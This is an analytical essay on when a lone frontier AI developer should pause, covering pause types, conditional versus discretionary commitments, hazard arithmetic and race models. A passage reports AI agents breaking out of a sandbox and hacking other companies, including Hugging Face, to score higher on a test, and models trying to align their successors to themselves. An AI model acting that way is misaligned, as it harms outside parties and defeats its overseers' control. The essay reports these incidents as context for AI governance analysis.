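# When one AI developer should pause alone, and how a pause promised in advance differs from one left to judgement

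## What would it mean for one AI developer to pause?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A pause is a temporary stop to some part of that work because the next model may be dangerous. The main dangers here are that its makers could not control it, or that it could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. A pause is unilateral if one company stops without any assurance that its rivals will do the same.

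Pacing is milder than pausing and means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours pacing but not pausing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

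### What stops and what carries on

A company develops a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and feedback on the results adjusts its behaviour. The company then tests the model, uses it internally, and sells access to customers. A company can pause any of these stages while continuing the others.

Most people take "pause" to mean a pause in training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports one such pause, in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January.

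A developer can also stop using a model internally, which is a less familiar kind of pause. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a strong model speeds up research before any customer has seen it. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Along with the training delay, Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei presented this as a small first step.

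A company can also finish a model and decline to release it. Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos when it revealed in April 2026 that the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Holding such a model back keeps criminals from misusing it, but doesn't limit what the model does inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios, they did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents were being tested, not used by customers, so a pause on release alone would not have prevented the break-in.

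The pause that followed was only partial. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. Right after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and it then let workloads resume one at a time. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had never before paused any part of development over safety. But OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development*, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Readers therefore learn very little from hearing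 that a developer has "paused" unless they also know which runs and uses stopped, and for how long.

A pause on training frees a lot of a frontier developer's main input, compute, which is the field's word for chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, name running existing models for paying customers and safety research as the two main uses for it. The economist Li Gan models a single lab's choice with illustrative numbers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). At full speed, the lab gives half of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If it pauses and moves the freed half to safety, the safety share rises to 55 percent, eleven times what it was. If it pauses and gives all its compute to customers, dedicated safety research stops as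 well.

A pausing company that uses its compute only to serve customers earns more revenue than one that also does safety research, and an outsider can check its pause more easily, since any training at all breaks the rule. If safety research is also allowed, somebody has to decide what counts. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find that very difficult, because most research will probably serve both safety and capability. Even under the customers-only rule, the company could still make some progress by generating training data for later use and finding cheaper ways to run its existing models. The group was writing about pauses ordered by a government, but a company that pauses voluntarily also has to decide how to divide its compute, and nobody is checking that it keeps to its decision.

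### Four ways to arrange a pause

Pauses also differ in what sets them off.

In an unconditional pause, the company stops immediately, regardless of its test results or what its rivals do. Anthropic's delay of pre-training comes close to this, since Amodei called it proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks, was a commitment of this type. Forlini reported that it had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached a level of danger labelled "Critical" in the policy.

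Some developers would pause only if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

The last arrangement is discretion, which leaves the decision to the leadership's judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an example in August 2026, when the news site DIGIT quoted him as saying that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely is another example. Outsiders can't check what a company's leaders feel or believe, so they can't show that the leaders broke their word, whereas a threshold in a published policy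 at least gives them something to argue from.

In practice these arrangements can overlap. OpenAI's August slowdown was based on a written threshold and, according to Altman, on the leadership's judgement. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a conditional promise among rivals. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when one of them finds any, the others pause too, until the models meet certain safety thresholds. Hassabis suggested a similar scheme in July 2026, in which developers would share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch and the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

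### Hazard, and where it comes from

In arguments about pausing, danger over time can be expressed as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. That leaves about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within the year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because the danger in a later month counts only if all the earlier months passed safely.

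Gan reaches the same figure with a method that is easier to use for longer periods. Gan adds up the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard *H*, which here is 0.12 for the year. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11 percent. Over five years at the same rate, *H* is 0.6 and the probability is about 45 percent.

One percent a month is only an example, but the AI Futures Project also uses it to illustrate a proposed legal limit on the existential risk each company may run. The project concedes that the figure is enormous by the standards of aviation.

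The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished the risk of being in some condition from the risk of moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates the first kind with asteroids. The longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely a collision becomes. The risk of a transition arises only when the transition begins, and it generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. AI usually counts as a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a single spike of risk. Delay may reduce that risk by giving people time to work on safety, but it also means more years of exposure to other risks.

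Gan applies the same division within AI, which suits a developer's decision better. State hazard is the danger that an existing model poses while people keep it running. It grows over time because each additional month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, not on how fast.

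A developer takes no steps during a pause, so its step hazard is zero. Its existing models still answer customers and write code, so their state hazard continues. Suppose, for illustration, that the current model carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a month and that training the next one carries a one-off risk of 3 percent. A six-month pause would expose the world to about 1.2 percent of state hazard, and the 3 percent risk would remain afterwards unless somebody had used the time to reduce it.

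Safety research can lower state hazard during a pause. In a companion paper on agreements between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan lets safety research continue through a pause, and the knowledge it produces lowers both the state hazard of the current models and the step hazard of later ones. A more direct way to cut state hazard is to take the current model out of use, which a pause on training does not do. The AI Futures Project discusses a company that catches its models trying to align their successors to themselves, and says that slowing down probably helps, but that the company really wants to withdraw the model until it has good safeguards.

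This arithmetic covers only one developer. If its rivals keep training, they keep taking steps, so the world's step hazard does not fall to zero.

### Why the question is live

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a policy on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. In February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped its pledge to pause. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement asking for the means to slow the whole field. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers publicly supported a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

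The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the option would exist if the world came to need it. They did not ask anyone to pause. Their reason was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

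Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone may be better off if all hold back, but whoever holds back alone stands to lose. The signatories know this pressure at first hand, so their account of it is well informed, but they also work for the companies whose conduct it excuses. Within weeks, OpenAI briefly stopped part of its training alone, so the pressure does not always prevent a company from acting by itself.

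Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

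None of the three promised to stop anything in the words that Berkowitz quotes. The only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic took on alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limits on the speed of progress were to wait for coordination with other companies and governments. ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do that. He wrote that if they waited for the government, people would know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

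If a developer thinks that its next model may be dangerous and expects its rivals to carry on, it has to work out when stopping alone would make a catastrophe less likely. Before that, while the danger is still hypothetical, it has to decide what to promise in advance and how much to leave to the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

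## When does pausing alone lower the total risk?

If one developer pauses and its rivals carry on, whether the world ends up safer depends on who builds the first dangerous model and how careful that company is.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that some company will sooner or later build the first dangerous system, meaning the first model whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that this developer builds it, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it does. Let *R* be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds it, averaged over the rivals. If the developer continues, the total risk is

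*C* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*R*

If the developer pauses, there is some chance *s* that its rivals match the pause. Everybody then has time for safety work, and the remaining risk is *m*. If the rivals carry on, the developer loses ground and its chance of being first falls to *q*′. It has presumably spent the time on safety, so its own risk changes too, to *r*′. The total risk after an unmatched pause is

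*U* = *q*′*r*′ + (1 − *q*′)*R*

Pausing is the safer choice when *sm* + (1 − *s*)*U* is less than *C*. As long as a matched pause is safer than an unmatched one, that happens when

*s* > (*U* − *C*) / (*U* − *m*)

The numerator is the risk that a pause adds if nobody follows, and the denominator is the difference the pause makes if everybody follows.

Suppose a developer has an even chance of being first (*q* = 0.5), and the risk is 10 percent if it is first and 20 percent if a rival is. Continuing gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 15 percent. Suppose also that an unmatched pause cuts the developer's chance of being first to 0.2 and its own risk to 4 percent, while a matched pause would bring the total risk down to 6 percent. The unmatched pause gives 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 16.8 percent. This is only 1.8 points worse than continuing, while a matched pause is 9 points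 better. The developer should pause if it thinks the chance of a match is higher than 1.8/10.8, or one in six.

If the developer's own risk is 20 percent instead of 10, continuing gives a total risk of 20 percent. Pausing alone still gives 16.8 percent, so the developer should pause even if it is sure that nobody will follow.

A little algebra explains the switch. The two totals can also be written as *C* = *R* − *q*(*R* − *r*) and *U* = *R* − *q*′(*R* − *r*′). A lone pause lowers the total risk when

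*q*′(*R* − *r*′) > *q*(*R* − *r*)

Each side of the comparison is the developer's chance of being first multiplied by its safety margin over its rivals. In the first example, the developer begins with a 50 percent chance and a margin of 10 points, which together reduce the world's risk by 5 points. After pausing alone, it has a 20 percent chance and a margin of 16 points, which reduce the risk by 3.2 points. If the developer is no safer than its rivals, it has no margin to lose, so any pause that makes it safer than they are lowers the total risk. Pausing alone can also lower the total risk when the developer is already somewhat safer than its rivals. With the other numbers unchanged, it does so if the developer's own risk before the pause is above 13.6 percent.

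The table shows variations on the example. In every row, *q* is 0.5, *R* is 20 percent and *m* is 6 percent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Own risk, before and after the pause | Chance of being first after the pause | Total risk if it continues | Total risk if it pauses and nobody follows | Pausing wins if the chance of a match exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 10%, then 4% | 20% | 15% | 16.8% | 17% |
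| As risky as its rivals | 20%, then 4% | 20% | 20% | 16.8% | No match needed |
| Very safe developer | 1%, then 0.4% | 20% | 10.5% | 16.1% | 55% |
| Hurried return | 10%, then 15% | 20% | 15% | 19% | 31% |
| Short pause | 10%, then 8% | 45% | 15% | 14.6% | No match needed |

A pause can make a developer more dangerous afterwards if it hurries to catch up. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, raised this concern about a pause confined to the West. If chip production continued, developers would resume with more hardware and catch up by progressing faster than they would have without the pause. He also expected some development to move to laxer jurisdictions, and called the overall effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous.

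The short pause is more relevant to what companies have actually done. Anthropic delayed pre-training for at least six weeks, with the stated purpose of securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improving its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, if a company gives up only a little of its chance of being first, a small reduction in its own risk is enough to lower the total. If that chance falls from 50 to 45 percent, the pause lowers the total risk once it brings the developer's own risk from 10 percent to below 8.9 percent.

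Nobody can measure these quantities, and *s* is especially hard to judge from outside. It is probably above zero. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. That was not a promise to follow a rival.

### Safer than whom?

Anthropic made the best-known case against pausing alone in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this had not happened yet. It repeated the point in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, writing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause.

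In the formula, this is the case where *r* is well below *R*. The argument is valid if the developer is sufficiently safer than whoever takes its place. But that depends on which rival gains the pausing developer's lost share, not just on the rivals' average risk. Suppose there are two rivals, each with a 25 percent chance of being first, and that one carries a risk of 10 percent and the other 30. Their average is still 20, so continuing still gives a total risk of 15 percent. If the lost share all goes to the careless rival, the total rises to 19.8 percent. If it all goes to the careful one, the total falls to 13.8 percent, and the lone pause was a good idea.

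Skipping precautions saves time, which is a reason to expect careless companies to benefit when another developer pauses. But a company also needs chips and researchers to reach the front, and skipping precautions provides neither. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, had itself stopped part of its training a few months before Anthropic did. Anyone who argues that a pause helps companies with weak protections should name the company they have in mind.

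How much a pause would weaken a company's ability to do safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. In his September essay Amodei described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. A company that stopped at that level would have plenty to study, though its findings would gradually apply less to the newest systems as rivals moved on.

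A more awkward problem is that every competitor can make the same argument about itself. Suppose two companies each have an even chance of being first, and each believes that its own risk is 10 percent and the other's is 20. Each calculates that the total risk is 15 percent if it continues and 16.8 percent if it pauses alone, so both continue. But they can't both be right. If both risks are really 20 percent, the total is also 20 percent, and either company could have lowered it by pausing alone.

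With more companies, the beliefs no longer have to contradict one another. Four out of five developers can each be safer than the average of the others if the fifth is unsafe enough. So when several companies each call themselves the careful one, any one of them could be right, but outsiders learn almost nothing from the claim.

The companies also gain from believing it. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Two months later, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This incentive is a reason to ask how far off Amodei's estimate of his rivals would have to be to change the conclusion, though it doesn't show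 that the estimate is mistaken. In the first example, pausing alone would lower the total risk if the rivals' risk were below 14 percent instead of 20, so the estimate would have to be more than 6 percentage points too high.

Two comments on StanislavKrym's post show how much depends on this estimate. RogerDearnaley supposed that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does, and concluded that "stopping unilaterally becomes a bad bet". With those numbers and an even chance of being first, continuing gives a risk of 30 percent, and leaving the race for good gives 40. But this comparison assumes that the pause is permanent, that nobody follows, and that the developer learns nothing from it. Afterimage guessed that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1 percent, if his company gets to superintelligence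 first. Such confidence makes a lone pause look worse, whether or not it is justified. In the table, a developer that believes this about itself needs a 55 percent chance of a match before it will pause, while one that puts its own risk at 10 percent needs only a 17 percent chance.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them, not to hurry to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. In recruitment, for example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

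If that works, Anthropic's presence lowers *R*, and a pause that weakened its influence would raise *R*. In the first example, a rise in *R* from 20 to 22 percent after an unmatched pause would lift the total to 18.4 percent and the required chance of a match to about 27 percent. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A leader that slows down may relieve some of the pressure that makes its rivals cut corners. If that brought *R* below 17.75 percent, the pause would lower the total risk even if nobody matched it.

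In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic's race to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for keeping the lead. Amodei is the only source for the recruitment story, and nobody seems to have measured either effect, so it is hard to say which is larger.

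### When dangers add up instead of replacing one another

So far we have assumed that one company's dangerous system replaces another's. This fits a contest in which the first superintelligent system determines the outcome, for better or worse, and later ones hardly matter. But many of the dangers people worry about also depend on the systems that come later.

Suppose instead that two developers both build their systems, and that each system carries an independent risk, 10 percent for the careful company's and 20 percent for its rival's. The chance that neither goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent. If the careful company stops and its rival carries on as before, the total falls to 20 percent. When each system adds its own risk, a pause by even the safest developer always lowers the total, however reckless the others are.

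The risk of internal accidents seems to add up across companies, because an accident at one does nothing to prevent an accident at another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The risk of model weights being stolen also roughly adds up, because each company that holds a dangerous model is another place to steal one from.

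Misuse falls in between. A criminal refused by a well-guarded model can try a badly guarded one, so if both are equally capable, withdrawing the well-guarded model may change very little. If the well-guarded model is much more capable, withdrawing it takes away help that the criminal couldn't get elsewhere, at least until a rival's model catches up.

The main reply on Anthropic's side is that a safe system can protect people from an unsafe one. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously. This protection could outweigh the added danger, but in the example, the careful company's system would have to cut the danger from its rival's system from 20 percent to about 11 percent before building it was better than stopping. The company's existing models might also provide much of that protection during a pause on training,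 in which case only the new model's extra protection would count in favour of building it.

Anthropic's policy is right that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. A lone pause can still make sense on that view, because when a careful developer stops, the total rises only if a less careful one takes its place or if the careful developer was protecting people from the others. A developer that argues against pausing alone should say which of these it expects to happen.

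### Errors of judgement

The calculation also assumes that developers know how dangerous the next step is. They don't, and some will misjudge it.

Suppose a step is too dangerous to take, and each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five see the danger is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. If one developer pauses, the chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead is about 59 percent, so pausing alone lowers the risk but leaves most of it in place.

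If a company correctly judges the step to be dangerous and holds back, there is still a 59 percent chance that at least one of the other four will proceed. If it proceeds instead, the chance that somebody takes the step rises to 100 percent, which eliminates the 41 percent chance that nobody would have. The company therefore can't justify proceeding on the ground that someone will do it anyway, though proceeding may still be defensible if it would take the step much more safely than the others.

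These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. If the developers rely on the same tests and share blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they all err at once or not at all, the chance that somebody proceeds is 20 percent however many developers there are, and removing one does not change it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this pattern in general. Each of *N* agents can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the action's true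 value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, four agents are enough for about an even chance that at least one acts.

The agents in this model all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. AI developers, however, stand to earn a great deal if the step turns out to be safe. This gives them a reason to lean towards optimism, so their chance of error may well be higher than in the model.

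Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by pooling information or by letting the group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until their conference at Asilomar the next year. An agent who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimated value before acting. In one worked case, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent that shares the power to act with one other should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold is 1.

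When any one company can build the dangerous system, a company that goes ahead imposes its judgement on all the others. A developer that pauses alone doesn't do this, since its rivals remain free to build. Calling its pause "unilateral" can therefore mislead, by suggesting that the developer is the unilateralist and should conform by carrying on with everybody else.

Some good outcomes need everyone to take part, so a single agent can spoil them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". In a joint pause, the developer who keeps training spoils the effort, so the most optimistic company again decides for everyone. A company that paused alone could be the spoiler only if something good could not happen without it, for example because nobody else could build a safe system. The most pessimistic company would then decide for everyone, and it would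 have reason to doubt its own pessimism.

Another difference is that Bostrom and colleagues assume an action has the same value whoever takes it, while Anthropic's argument depends on the value varying with who acts. The disagreement over lone pauses is largely about this assumption. A developer that accepts it has no reason to go ahead with a step it thinks harmful, but rejecting it means having to defend the claim to be safer than the others.

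One objection to the principle is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. A later essay is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. This objection doesn't count against pausing alone, because a company that stops while the rest of its industry is racing is also defying its peers.

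### One's own part in a harm that others would cause

Everything above treats a point of risk as equally bad whoever causes it. Many people don't think about responsibility that way.

In the first example, a lone pause that nobody follows raises the total risk from 15 to 16.8 percent, but lowers the chance that this developer itself causes a catastrophe from 5 to 0.8 percent. The total risk is what matters to someone who cares only about outcomes. But people who think there are risks no company may impose on others without their agreement will look at the developer's own risk, and may conclude that it should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

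Christiano supported responsible scaling policies and thought that very good ones could cut the risk tenfold. He still found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible". He also thought that continuing development at the 2023 level of risk was defensible, given a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger. One reader replied that this may be defensible for an individual company or country but isn't sensible for the world as a whole. The problem is hard largely because both views can be true.

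One argument for considering total risk is that victims of a catastrophe gain nothing from a more careful company having stayed out of it. But "someone else would do it" excuses far too much. It would excuse selling poison to a murderer because the shop next door also stocks it. This excuse also relies on a forecast of what others will do, made by a company that wants to continue, and if every company relies on that forecast, each helps make it come true.

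Extreme numbers make both views harder to accept. Suppose a developer has an even chance of being first, and would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it were, compared with 50 percent for its rivals. Leaving the race for good would reduce its own contribution to the total risk from 1 percent to zero, but raise the total from 26 percent to 50. It is hard to believe that it ought to leave. Now suppose the developer's risk is 19 percent and its rivals' is 20. By staying, it takes on a 9.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in order to lower the total from 20 percent to 19.5. That others would do worse is a strong reason to stay if they would do much worse, but a very weak one if they would do about the same.

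Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if safe AI came to look impossible, which seems to be an absolute limit. But if every developer's risk were close to 100 percent, stopping alone would hardly change the total, since rivals would go on to cause the same disaster. The promise makes sense if Anthropic thinks that stopping might persuade the others to do the same, or that it shouldn't cause such a harm itself even if it can't stop others from causing it. Either of these can also be a reason to stop when the risk is well below 100 percent.

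### Delayed benefits and lost revenue

A pause also has drawbacks unrelated to catastrophe. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. For people who are seriously ill, a delay of months can determine whether they live long enough to be cured.

But if rivals carry on, they also keep producing the benefits. Someone who says a lone pause is pointless because others will build the same systems anyway can't also say that it deprives the world of cures for long. A matched pause does delay the benefits. Suppose that safe AI would bring benefits at a steady rate for fifty years, that a catastrophe would wipe them all out, and that a matched pause lasts six months. The delay removes 1 percent of the benefits, but the fall in risk from 15 to 6 percent raises the chance of having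 them from 85 to 94 percent. The expected benefit therefore rises from 85 percent of the full amount to about 93 percent. The delay looks much worse if the pause lasts for years or does little for safety.

Amodei also fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, partly because of the power they would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. If an analyst counts that outcome as a harm within *R*, a lone pause becomes less attractive. How much less depends on how likely such a state, rather than another American company, is to take the lead.

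Lost revenue is different because the company bears it. It affects the world's risk only if the money would have paid for safety work or influence. But it can easily affect the company's decision. Suppose its leaders treat the lost revenue as equivalent to 2 extra points of catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone follows. In the first example, they would then want a 35 percent chance of another developer matching the pause, instead of 17 percent. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

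Even an actor that cares only about itself may have reason to pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, rather than two companies, that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For each state, the paper calculates a "unilateral break threshold", which is how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the value of winning safely, before the state does better to pause while its rival races.

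If both racers carry the same 15 percent risk and a pause removes it, then by the break-even formula a lone pause lowers the total risk whenever the state that pauses keeps any chance of being first. The prize for being first discourages that state from pausing. In one of the outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading state pauses anyway because it fears a catastrophe and is still likely to win, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. A leader can do this only if its lead is large enough to last through the pause.

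## How long can a leading developer wait, and what does the wait buy?

The break-even formula takes as given the developer's chance of being first after a pause, but that chance depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast rivals close the gap. Gan models this for two countries, a leader and a follower, in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything. Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The leader splits its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.

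Capability research speeds up because it gets more compute each month and because AI does much of the work. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed, but AI's contribution means that the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the leader covers the second half of the index in the last three months.

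Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which scales down both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, a paused leader that uses eleven times as much compute for safety research gains knowledge only 2.16 times as fast.

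These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured them. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk to about 40 percent, the project's guess for what good regulation could achieve. So the model partly assumes that a pause helps a lot. In the paper on a single lab, Gan cites people who think the danger is much smaller, including forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

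### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, for example by training on the output of the leader's models or stealing the leader's methods. Gan calls the copying diffusion, and assumes that it closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the follower's own research adds *a* per month, its total speed is *a* + δ*G* per month.

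When the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and it covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. If *a* stays constant, catching up takes

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

months. The raw lead is shorter, because it is the time the follower would need at its starting speed, or *G*/(*a* + δ*G*).

Suppose the leader pauses when it is 100 points ahead. Each month, the follower closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap by copying and another 3.4 points through its own research. It starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months (the raw lead). But copying adds less as the gap shrinks, so the first 50 points take nearly four months and the last 50 take more than eight, or about twelve months in all.

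Gan's full calibration, where research speeds up over time, also assumes that the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. These assumptions are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the US lead over China at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan worked backwards from them to calculate that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a raw lead of eight months would imply 58 percent, and a lead of four months 94 percent.

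A leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, matching that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. But at that pace the gap shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves the leader no time to react if the follower speeds up.

### When a slower leader makes the world less safe

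The table shows Gan's simulated chance that either country causes a catastrophe before one of them completes the takeoff. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. All the figures are illustrative, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the leader | Part caused by the follower |
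| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Keeps research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Raises safety to 25 percent of compute at customers' expense | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Slows down whenever its monthly hazard reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
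| Uses only older AI models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

If the follower is racing, the last two policies raise the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent, even though they lower the leader's own chance of causing one from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. Both slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI models are most dangerous. The leader therefore spends longer at a high level of capability, which gives the follower time to nearly catch up with weaker safeguards. Holding research to a small share of compute spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and does much better.

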